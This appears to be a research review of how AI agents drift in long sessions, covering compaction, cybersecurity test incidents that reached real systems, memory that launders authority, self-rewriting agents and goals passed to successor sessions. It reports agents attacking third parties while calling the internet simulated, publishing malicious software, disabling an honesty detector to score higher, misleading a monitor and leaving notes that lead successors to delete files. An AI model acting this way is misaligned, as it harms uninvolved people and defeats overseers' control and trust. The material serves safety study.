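An agent's conduct can also change within a single long session. Some tasks run for more than a day and take over a thousand steps, and by then most of the context is text that the agent wrote or fetched itself. The model reads each new tool result along with that text, so an early guess about the situation can affect how it interprets everything that follows. When compaction replaces the context with a summary, the summary may well keep the guess but leave out the observations it was based on.

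### How "may be" becomes "is"

Suppose the office agent's owner asks it to try out a new billing program on a practice copy of the customer list. The agent sends a few invoices, and one reply is signed with the name of a real company. The agent writes that there is perhaps a 75% chance this is a simulation, but that the reply looked genuine. A few hours later the context is nearly full, and the agent writes in its summary, "Working in a simulation. 40 invoices sent, 60 to go." The summary is a fair account of the work, but it leaves out the odd reply and the agent's uncertainty. If a customer then complains about a bill she doesn't owe, the agent may assume from the summary that she is simulated too.

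Suppose such a complaint is four times as likely if the customers are real. An agent that had kept its estimate would start with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a simulation. One complaint would lower them to 3 to 4, a 43% probability of a simulation, and the agent should stop and ask. If the agent instead treats the flat statement in its summary as odds of 99 to 1, the complaint lowers them only to 99 to 4, or 96%, and it carries on. It would take four complaints in total to bring the odds below even. If a new summary restores the flat statement after every third complaint, the odds never fall that far, however many customers complain.

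The agent can also go wrong before any compaction, by deciding that the complaint is a realistic detail in a well-made exercise. A good enough exercise would produce the same evidence as the real situation, so an agent that takes this idea seriously can explain away any evidence that the situation is real.

Agents drop evidence from their context because doing so helps them work. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a passage, save a note about it and delete the original from the context. These models scored up to 52% on a difficult research test, while ordinary models scored around 5%. The training rewarded a correct final answer in the right format, so it favoured keeping a doubt in the notes only where the doubt affected the answer.

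### Four tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to third parties' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a secret on a target machine. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

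The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations. The agent reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881 and soon planned to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It eventually published a package, which 15 outside machines installed, probably all belonging to security companies that were checking new software. One of them leaked its login details, and the agent used these to get into the company's database. Throughout, the agent generally described the internet as simulated in its reasoning, and it took the companies' scanners for scripted actors.

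The other three cases began with an agent that couldn't finish its task:

- An internal research model lost its target when the test software shut the machine down after 24 hours. It decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet and broke into a neighbouring system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret, then came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked that. It did so in four separate runs.
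- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times over the course of the run, and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that this description was too generous, and that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, which its pre-release tests had not predicted. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but METR, an independent evaluation group, has since agreed to investigate as well.

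### The same evidence without the context

To test how much the context mattered, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the task, the agent had clearly read only three results, or about 1%, that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

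The agent and the copies had the same weights, so the context must account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the agent's figures come from what it happened to write as it worked. The agent also had a good reason to expect a simulation, since its prompt had described one, and the copies did not have that information.

The internal research model allows a fairer comparison, because it spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had reached was real. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the agent's evidence pointed to the real internet, while the agent judged that 31% did. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a rare outcome.

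The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and then moved between 5% and 25%. After the first compaction, at around action 870, it fell to almost zero and stayed there while the agent published its software. After the second, at around action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%.

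From the billing example, we would expect the first of these changes but not the second. Anthropic notes both without explaining them. The second summary may have left out the agent's long record of explaining evidence away, or described the situation more cautiously. But most of the decline happened over 600 actions before the first compaction, so the agent's reading of its own growing context seems to have done more harm than the summaries did.

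### Evidence that changed words but not actions

Mythos 5 was about as likely to act outside its test environment when it had stronger evidence that its target was real, so belief in a simulation doesn't seem to explain why it went ahead. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, edited the preceding tool result to make the system look more real, and let the model continue for five turns. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these continuations, up from about 11% before the edit. It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of them, as it had before the edit. In one continuation, it wrote that this looked like the real site or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

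The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers added a line to the tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued the upload by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The agent's own recent activity also affected whether it stopped. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When one turn of its own work followed the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and when three turns followed, 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth. The Bayesian account of in-context learning would also predict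 this effect.

### Whether the belief drove the action or excused it

Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation plainly affected what it said. To count as a belief in the functional sense, the claim would also have to reflect something that affected the agent's actions. There are several reasons to suspect that it was mainly an excuse for what the agent was going to do anyway.

The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

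Researchers also used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the agent's reasoning referred to a simulation, the description contained a sign that the environment was real. Such tools sometimes invent things, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

The other two models' beliefs did affect their actions. The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. In replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

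Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. The table shows how often it went on to engage with the company's systems after different edits to the transcript.

| Edit | Continuations that engaged the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
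| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

After the banner, most of the remaining activity was reading pages. The model believed it had permission, but whenever the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded that it had none. It had almost never raised that question itself.

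The most natural reading of the Mythos 5 results lies between the two explanations. The agent was set on finishing its task, and the idea of a simulation removed an objection. The idea only had to be possible to do this, so evidence that made it less likely hardly mattered until a single line ruled it out. The research model behaved somewhat similarly. When it saw only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked nothing, but it always went on to search for other targets that might be simulated. When it had an approved way to give up, it did so in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Removing the pressure to finish therefore worked better than most of the evidence.

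If this is right, a more accurate summary would help agents like Opus 4.7 more than agents like Mythos 5, because Opus 4.7's actions follow what it thinks it is allowed to do. Researchers could test this by replaying a run from a compaction and changing only how the summary describes the situation.

An excuse can also mislead others. A monitoring model that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

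Training also played a part. Many of the tasks Anthropic uses to train its models are simulations, which may incline a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic also left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, and it now considers this a mistake. In a staged version of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, but in the staged version that was true.

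### The UK incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident a few weeks before Anthropic's assessment appeared. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, having deliberately switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

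In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Agents also left public messages for one another. OpenAI's agents had done the same in the hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

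The attack on the software project apparently began when the agent misread a search result. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that the agent searched for words related to the exercise and found a project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. The diagram's timeline covers 34.5 hours.

Compaction may help explain how long this mistake lasted. The automatic compaction in AISI's testing software starts by default when the context is 90% full, and the agent's goals persisted through several compactions. AISI's technical report calls compaction an important influence on the agent's behaviour, since a summary can carry a false assumption into the next context. But an assumption that survives a summary might have lasted just as long without one, and AISI's shorter public account doesn't include compaction among the causes. It lists the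 agent's persistence, the open internet, the lack of explicit limits and an error in some prompts that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within its scope. That error can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet and the missing filters.

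AISI said in August that it couldn't be certain how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in an October follow-up, AISI repeatedly gave Mythos 5 information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and the model kept trying. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and then continued.

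This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September result, in which one clear line stopped the upload, though the wording or the stage of the task may explain the difference. Either way, it strengthens the case that Mythos 5 was using the simulation as an excuse. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the AISI transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Models with different weights can therefore behave very differently in similar contexts.

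### Claims that gain authority in memory

When a model condenses a history into notes, it can leave out who said something and how sure they were. The note "The user lives in Seattle" could come from the user herself or from a document about her. An agent should be allowed to change her address in the company's records only if she gave the information herself.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim, and in the other, the same claim comes from a tool result or the agent's own suggestion and the user never adopts it. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems.

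In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims gained authority that their source didn't justify. In the remaining one, the model saved none of the unendorsed claims. On average, models turned 17.8% of these claims into something like an established fact or a decision by the user, saved 8.2% with the source intact and left out the rest. So about two thirds of the saved claims had gained authority. Rates ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.5's rate was low partly because it saved so few claims. When the researchers required models to save the claim, the average rate under the simplest instructions rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Telling the models to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed lowered it to 9.9%.

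Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a prepared memory and a task that depended on it. The table shows how often the agents took the action when the original source didn't permit it, and how often they took it when the user had authorised it.

| Form of the memory | Acted without permission | Acted with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim alone, with a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
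| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim alone, with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row had to be close, because without the source the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. The general warning only made agents act less often in both cases. Describing the source in words helped surprisingly little. The label, a separate field recording which actions the claim may authorise, worked much better.

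In a test of the whole process, a model labelled each memory automatically by working out which message it came from. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The labels followed a simple policy that only the user can authorise an action. This policy would treat a manager's genuine approval as unendorsed if it arrived in an email that the agent opened with a tool.

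A log of an agent's own actions can also be mistaken for permission. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers wrote an agent's log back into its history for three rounds. The model that maintained the memory created 171 records of permission based only on the agent's log lines, compared with 4 when the researchers added neutral text instead. Unauthorised actions rose by less than 3 percentage points. The effect on permitted actions was larger, with the agent taking them less often than the comparison group, by 14.3 points in the third round. Writing the log back once had no effect, so the damage built up with repetition.

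### Rules that summaries leave out

Compaction can also remove standing instructions. The ConstraintRot benchmark covers 1,323 episodes with seven model families. Vaughan (2026), who writes about coding agents, reports that agents never broke a policy while its full text was in the context. After compaction they broke it 30% of the time, and for some models the rate reached 59%. Putting the policy back in the context, which took about 47 tokens, reduced violations to zero.

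*What Compaction Destroys* covers 20 agent configurations in commercial use. Claude Code's compaction preserved 53% of safety rules with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The study attributes such losses to compressing rules and logs at the same rate, although only the rules depend on exact wording. If a summary shortens "never email clients without approval" to "take care with client emails", an office agent can follow its instructions and still email a client without approval.

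These agents obeyed the rule whenever they could see it, so the problem is easy to fix. It may be harder to fix in an agent already pursuing a course of action, since Mythos 5 usually ignored the reminder about its scope after only three more turns of its own work.

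## Instructions, tools and workflows that agents rewrite

Some agents now revise their own prompts, tools and code, and keep the revisions that score best on a test. The model's weights stay the same, but a single revision can affect every later task. If compaction drops a rule, the developer can restore it from the original instructions, but this is harder if the agent has rewritten them.

### Rewriting a prompt from feedback

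Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that improves the prompts of an AI system by trying out new versions. The system may have several modules, each of them a model call with its own prompt. GEPA repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a version of the system from a pool, which at first holds only the original. It favours versions that have the top score on many of the validation tasks.
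2. It runs that version on a few training tasks and records the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. A language model reads this record and writes a new prompt for one module.
4. GEPA runs the same few tasks again. If the average score has improved, it adds the new version to the pool and scores it on the validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average score. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 38 to 69. The average over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2. One module's prompt began as one line asking for a search query and grew into a page of advice. For instance, if the question is about a whole region but the first document gives the population of a small parish, the module should search for the region next.

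Anyone can read such a prompt, but as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the effect of a small change may be hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the score, so that GEPA searched for a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini do as badly as possible without contradicting the task. GEPA added some trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which a reviewer would probably have found odd but harmless. Accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most answers with the words "final answer" in place of a number.

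### An agent that edits its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent change its own program. A Gödel machine is a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

The archive starts with one simple agent that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, an agent from the archive reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then tries to fix 10 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, followed by 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents try another 140. The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a better one. Agents with high scores and few offspring are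 the most likely to become parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of bugs solved had risen from 20% to 50% without any change to the model. The agents had learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The improved code also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

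The agents couldn't edit the outer loop that chose parents and ran the tests. Some other systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also let agents edit the procedure for self-modification, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### Safeguards that cost points

Suppose the office agent's owner lets it revise its own procedure and scores each version by how many of 100 requests it finishes the same day. The original version waits for a manager's approval before sending reports to clients, and finishes 88. A revised version sends reports at once and copies in the manager. It finishes 94, so it replaces the original. This removes a safeguard, though nobody intended that and the model may have made the change only to save time. If the approval step had been preventing one serious mistake a month, the score would not include that benefit, because it counts only requests finished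 the same day.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that selection will tend to remove any safety check that lowers performance, unless safety is part of the score. By the same reasoning, a requirement that doesn't lower performance should survive. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested GEPA and two similar optimizers on prompts that included such unscored requirements, for example to cite sources. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 percentage points while citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points.

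Most of that fall came from a 200-token limit on responses. The new prompts led the model to reason before answering, and between 13.9% and 47.0% of responses hit the limit before they reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the loss in content was under 1 point. The optimised prompts did break an explicit rule about the form of the output, but the scoring was too lenient to penalise this. This fits the argument fairly well, because citing sources presumably reduced accuracy very little, whereas the format rule got in the way of reasoning that raised the score.

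In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's safety changes when it can rewrite itself. They gave an agent acting as a personal assistant a fictional user's emails, finances and health records, and let it rewrite its instructions, memory rules or tools. The agent received feedback on whether it had completed a task, but never on whether it had acted safely. Completion on later tasks rose from 35.7% to 47.2%. Agents that had rewritten themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unchanged agents failed none.

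That contrast is partly due to how the tests were chosen, because the researchers had searched for ones that only the changed agents would fail. Across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, the changed agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. These rates are a better guide to the size of the effect, though they still come from a search for failures. Among the 720 tests, agents that had rewritten their tools failed most often, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for those that had rewritten their instructions and 37.1% for those that had rewritten their memory rules. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

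### A perfect score from a disabled check

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a case that arose when the system was used to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fault was that, in long contexts, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the developers' software added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. The same markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 honestly, building on earlier changes such as deleting tool calls that had never happened. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector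 found nothing even though the fault remained.

A comment in the new code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which reads like routine tidying. The agents couldn't see the detector's code, and this kind of cheating was more common when they could. But a search that selects for high scores will favour such a change whether or not the model understood its effect on the detector.

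### Tools that agents write or download

Shao and colleagues tested tools as well as memory. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool for something harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The second task called for similar work in a riskier setting, such as unpacking an archive whose file paths pointed to system files outside the folder.

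On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool was flawed in slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. These figures don't show how much of the danger came from reusing tools, because a model might have made the same mistakes with a tool written from scratch for the second task.

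One of the researchers' handwritten cases isolates the effect of reuse better. An agent wrote a tool to find personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer data. The tool suited that job, but the agent then used it on medical records without checking whether it was suitable for them. It missed ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Agents can also adopt other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the samples into tools. Qwen3 235B refused most often, at 7.28% of the samples, while GPT-4o refused 0.27%. When the researchers told the models to assess safety first, refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3 235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could apparently detect much of the malicious code but rarely checked for it unprompted.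 Some of the rise may reflect general caution, which a test on clean projects would reveal.

### Workflows and divided tasks

A workflow is the sequence of model calls that an agent's software makes, with rules for passing results between them. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve a workflow for programming problems. AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5 72B and searched for 20 rounds. The best workflow it found made three independent attempts and used another call to choose among them.

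That is a sensible way to write better code, but when the researchers asked for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. They found that the choosing step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages to simulate this.

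Choosing among three attempts may explain why refusals fell so far. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the choosing step always picks an answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. That would happen 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. Real refusals probably cluster on the same requests, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, a workflow can become much less safe without any single attempt becoming less safe. Adding an instruction to the choosing step to pay attention to safety lowered the attack success rate only a little, to 77.5%.

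Dividing a task among subagents (separate model calls that each handle one part) also changes what each one knows. Suppose the office agent has one subagent collect the staff's home addresses, another put them in a spreadsheet and a third email the file to a given recipient. The first doesn't know where the addresses are going, and the third may not know what the file contains. An agent that saw the whole request could notice that it was sending home addresses to a stranger. Lin and colleagues make the same point about tools for reading, summarising and emailing files, which together can leak data even if each is permitted. This argument is based on how such systems are built, and researchers could measure the effect by giving the same harmful requests to a single agent and to a divided one.

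Limiting the information a subagent receives can also protect people's privacy. In one of GEPA's six tasks, a trusted model has to get help from an outside model while revealing as little private information as possible. The score covers both answer quality and privacy, and GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 78.6 to 94.5. But an outside model that receives less information is less able to judge what its help will be used for.

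### Whether small losses compound

Lin and colleagues warn that small losses of safety can add up over many generations of an agent. They calculate that if compliance with safety rules falls by 1% per generation, it will have fallen by 40% after 50 generations. In symbols,

S_n = S_0(1 − r)^n

where S_0 is the initial compliance, S_n the compliance after n generations and r the share lost in each. With r at 0.01 and n at 50, the factor is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the loss is 39.5%. The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is an illustration and not a measurement. The calculation also assumes that the loss is constant, that nobody corrects it and that selection never favours safety.

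The rate at which safety declines has varied in experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, safety fell early and then mostly levelled off. If we divide their longest run, of over 800 tasks, into 50 equal generations, the share of requests not carried out fell by an average of between 0.1% and 0.2% per generation. For AFlow's workflow, the same measure fell from 45.6% to 16.9% within 20 rounds, an average of about 5% per round or more. Much of that loss may have come in a single step, when the search added the choosing call. Lin and colleagues expect sudden collapses as well as gradual decline. There is also little long-run evidence. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked safety over a long period of self-revision.

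Even modest correction changes the result a great deal. Suppose each generation also recovers a share k of the compliance that is missing:

S_(n+1) = (1 − r)S_n + k(1 − S_n)

If r is 1% and k is 5%, compliance that starts at 100% falls to 84% after 50 generations and never drops below k/(r + k), or 83%.

Whether correction happens depends on how the system chooses what to run. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models make a permission-checking program cheaper to run. One way to do this was to store a permission and check it again only when the user's access token changed. This shortcut passed every test until the researchers added a rule that let someone withdraw permission without changing the token.

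The researchers then continued the search with archive software from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. In 22 of 48 runs, an unsafe program stayed in use because of its old score, even though the archive already held a correct one. When the researchers retested the archived programs and updated their scores, none of the 48 runs ended with a program that was unsafe on the main tests, but three ended with one that was unsafe on a separate set. In another experiment, the researchers tested programs fully from the start and got correct ones that still cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing.

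Stricter checks can also block useful changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%.

Selection can favour safety if the score includes it, as GEPA's privacy task shows, but this depends on how well the score measures safety. The detector for imaginary tool calls was meant to make agents more honest, but the agent with the best score had disabled it. Lin and colleagues add that an agent that behaves safely only during tests could outscore one that always behaves safely, even when doing so makes it perform worse.

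Their calculation does show a real problem with comparing each version only with the one before it. If compliance starts at 90%, a 1% loss brings it to 89.1%. On a test of 500 requests, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two versions by about 2 percentage points, so nobody would notice the loss. After ten such losses, compliance is 81.4%, and a comparison with the original version would show the drop clearly.

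## How goals pass to later sessions and other agents

In most of the experiments so far, agents became less safe as a side effect of ordinary work, or because a search selected for high scores. They weren't trying to influence later sessions. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (May 2025), Alex Mallen, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries about agents that do try. "Memetic" here means that values pass from one holder to the next, as jokes and rumours do.

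### Why an agent would pass a goal on

Suppose the office agent is determined to finish a report by five o'clock. Once the report is done, the agent has nothing left to pursue and no reason to mention its determination in its notes. Now suppose that in one session out of many thousands, the agent comes to want the company to abolish manager approval. It can't achieve this in one session, but later sessions might if they wanted it too, so the agent has a reason to write a note that would persuade them.

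Mallen makes the same point about any long-term goal that requires influence. An agent with such a goal has a reason to make later instances share it, and many such goals are dangerous. So if a large deployment occasionally produces odd goals, memory will tend to preserve the ones developers least want.

In Mallen's own example, an AI sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AIs. It usually does something small about this within its current task, but occasionally it writes a prominent note urging later instances to do more, in a memory that people can't read. Over many rounds, the concern could grow strong enough for the AI to secretly tamper with the training of future models. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might even be justifiable.

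He went further in 2026, in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calling such spread the most plausible way, in the near future, for a model to end up working consistently against its developers. A model that picks up a goal after release doesn't have to conceal it through nearly all of its tests, as a model that acquired a hidden goal in training would, because the situation that brings the goal out, such as an unusually ambitious task, may never have come up in testing. The agent may not need a plan either. It might just continue a bad pattern it finds in a shared codebase, much as models in earlier experiments continued the bad advice in their contexts.

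In 2025 Mallen called this danger speculative, because he knew of no clear example and couldn't tell which kind of memory the values would spread through. In 2026 he still thought it quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and stealth. He expects those obstacles to disappear as models improve.

### When one note becomes many

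Whether memory can make a rare goal common depends on how many new notes each note leads to. Let R be the average number of later sessions that adopt the goal in a note and also write a new note about it. If n sessions load the note before it goes out of use, a share a of them adopt the goal, and a share w of those write it down again, then

R = n × a × w

One original note leads on average to R notes in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and R^k in the k-th.

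Suppose that 50 sessions of the office agent load each note before someone clears the folder. If 4% of them adopt the goal and a quarter of those write a new note, R is 50 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.5. The expected total number of notes is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. Each note leads two sessions on average to adopt the goal, so one spontaneous case leads to four more. If the goal arises spontaneously in one session out of 10,000, memory raises its frequency to about five in 10,000.

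If the company pools the notes of four such offices, 200 sessions load each note. R rises to 2, although the agent is no more easily persuaded than before, and the tenth generation contains 1,024 new notes on average. If sessions respond independently, about a fifth of these lines of notes still die out by chance, usually early on. Growth also slows once most sessions have the note, because additional copies then mostly reach sessions that already have one, but by then the goal's initial rarity hardly matters.

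*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold for agents that meet in pairs. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 10%, for example, the threshold is ten other agents.

A note can do plenty of harm even if R is zero. If nobody rewrites the note in the pooled store, eight of the 200 sessions that load it will still adopt the goal.

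### Whether selection among notes is milder than training

A commenter on Mallen's 2025 post doubted that dangerous goals would win out in this way, because they expected selection among text memories to be less intense and more benign than the reinforcement learning that models already go through. If that training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, the commenter argued, a few rounds of note-writing probably won't either. A note that helps only after six months can go through very few rounds of selection, while one that helps with the next task can go through many. The commenter therefore expected memory to spread the faults that developers already see in training, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests.

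In the replies, which appear to be his, Mallen accepted that a good result in training lowers the risk, but not by enough to make it the smaller of the two risks. Almost nothing a model does during training matters once the exercise is over, whereas real work stays in place, and later instances can continue or undo it. An agent in the middle of a real project therefore has more reason to think about its successors. A long-term goal may also persist because the agent that holds it tries to preserve it, even if shorter-term motives would have been better suited to spreading. Mallen also thought, with low confidence, that long-term reasoning is the most likely way for an agent to start exploiting memory at all.

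The commenter accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally after release, but predicted that even a search much more hostile than anything that happens naturally wouldn't find notes that make a current Claude or GPT model scheme while its weights stay fixed. Scheming here means that the model hides its aims while working towards them. Two experiments from 2026 ran searches of roughly this kind.

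### A goal left for the next session

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would pass a misaligned goal to a well-behaved successor. The study used 20 scenarios and 11 models, with two sessions in each run.

In the first session, a system prompt makes the agent misaligned, but the agent can't carry out the harmful act. It may lack the tool or permission, or the occasion may not have arisen. It has a persistent memory, which the scaffold describes only as a place for notes that survive resets. Its successor then gets an ordinary system prompt and an unrelated task, in an environment where the harmful act is possible. Only the memory carries over from the first session, and the scaffold loads it in full.

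In one scenario, the misaligned agent believes that pages outsiders can edit are a threat and should be deleted unread. Its own task is read-only and its copy of the project doesn't include the wiki folder, so it writes the rule in its notes. Its successor, which is preparing work for release and has permission to delete files, finds the wiki folder and deletes it, along with the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

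Half of the scenarios involve plainly harmful acts, such as deleting the only off-site backup of a computing cluster. The other half involve acts that Das and colleagues call undesirable, meaning that they are wrong in context. In one, an assistant rewrites an angry email before sending it, although the user had dictated the exact words. Some undesirable acts are serious, such as reporting an innocent bank customer as a fraudster.

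A run counted as a success only if the misaligned agent's note carried the goal and the successor then made the tool call that the scenario defined as misaligned. Software checked the tool call. A language model judged the note by comparing it with notes from an agent that had done the same task under a neutral prompt. Its judgments matched a human's on all 24 notes the researchers used to check it.

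The researchers varied the prompt in the first session. An explicit prompt named the act and sometimes hinted that later sessions would have to carry it out. A values-only prompt described what the agent believed and cared about, and another model rejected any version that stated the goal or told the agent to save it. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Opening prompt | Harmful scenarios | Undesirable scenarios | All scenarios |
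|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit goal | 48% | 68% | 58% |
| Values only | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Neutral (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages for the two misaligned prompts cover ten models and leave out Claude Fable 5, because its provider's safety filter blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. With an explicit goal, success ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With values only, it ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all 11 models succeeded in at least one scenario.

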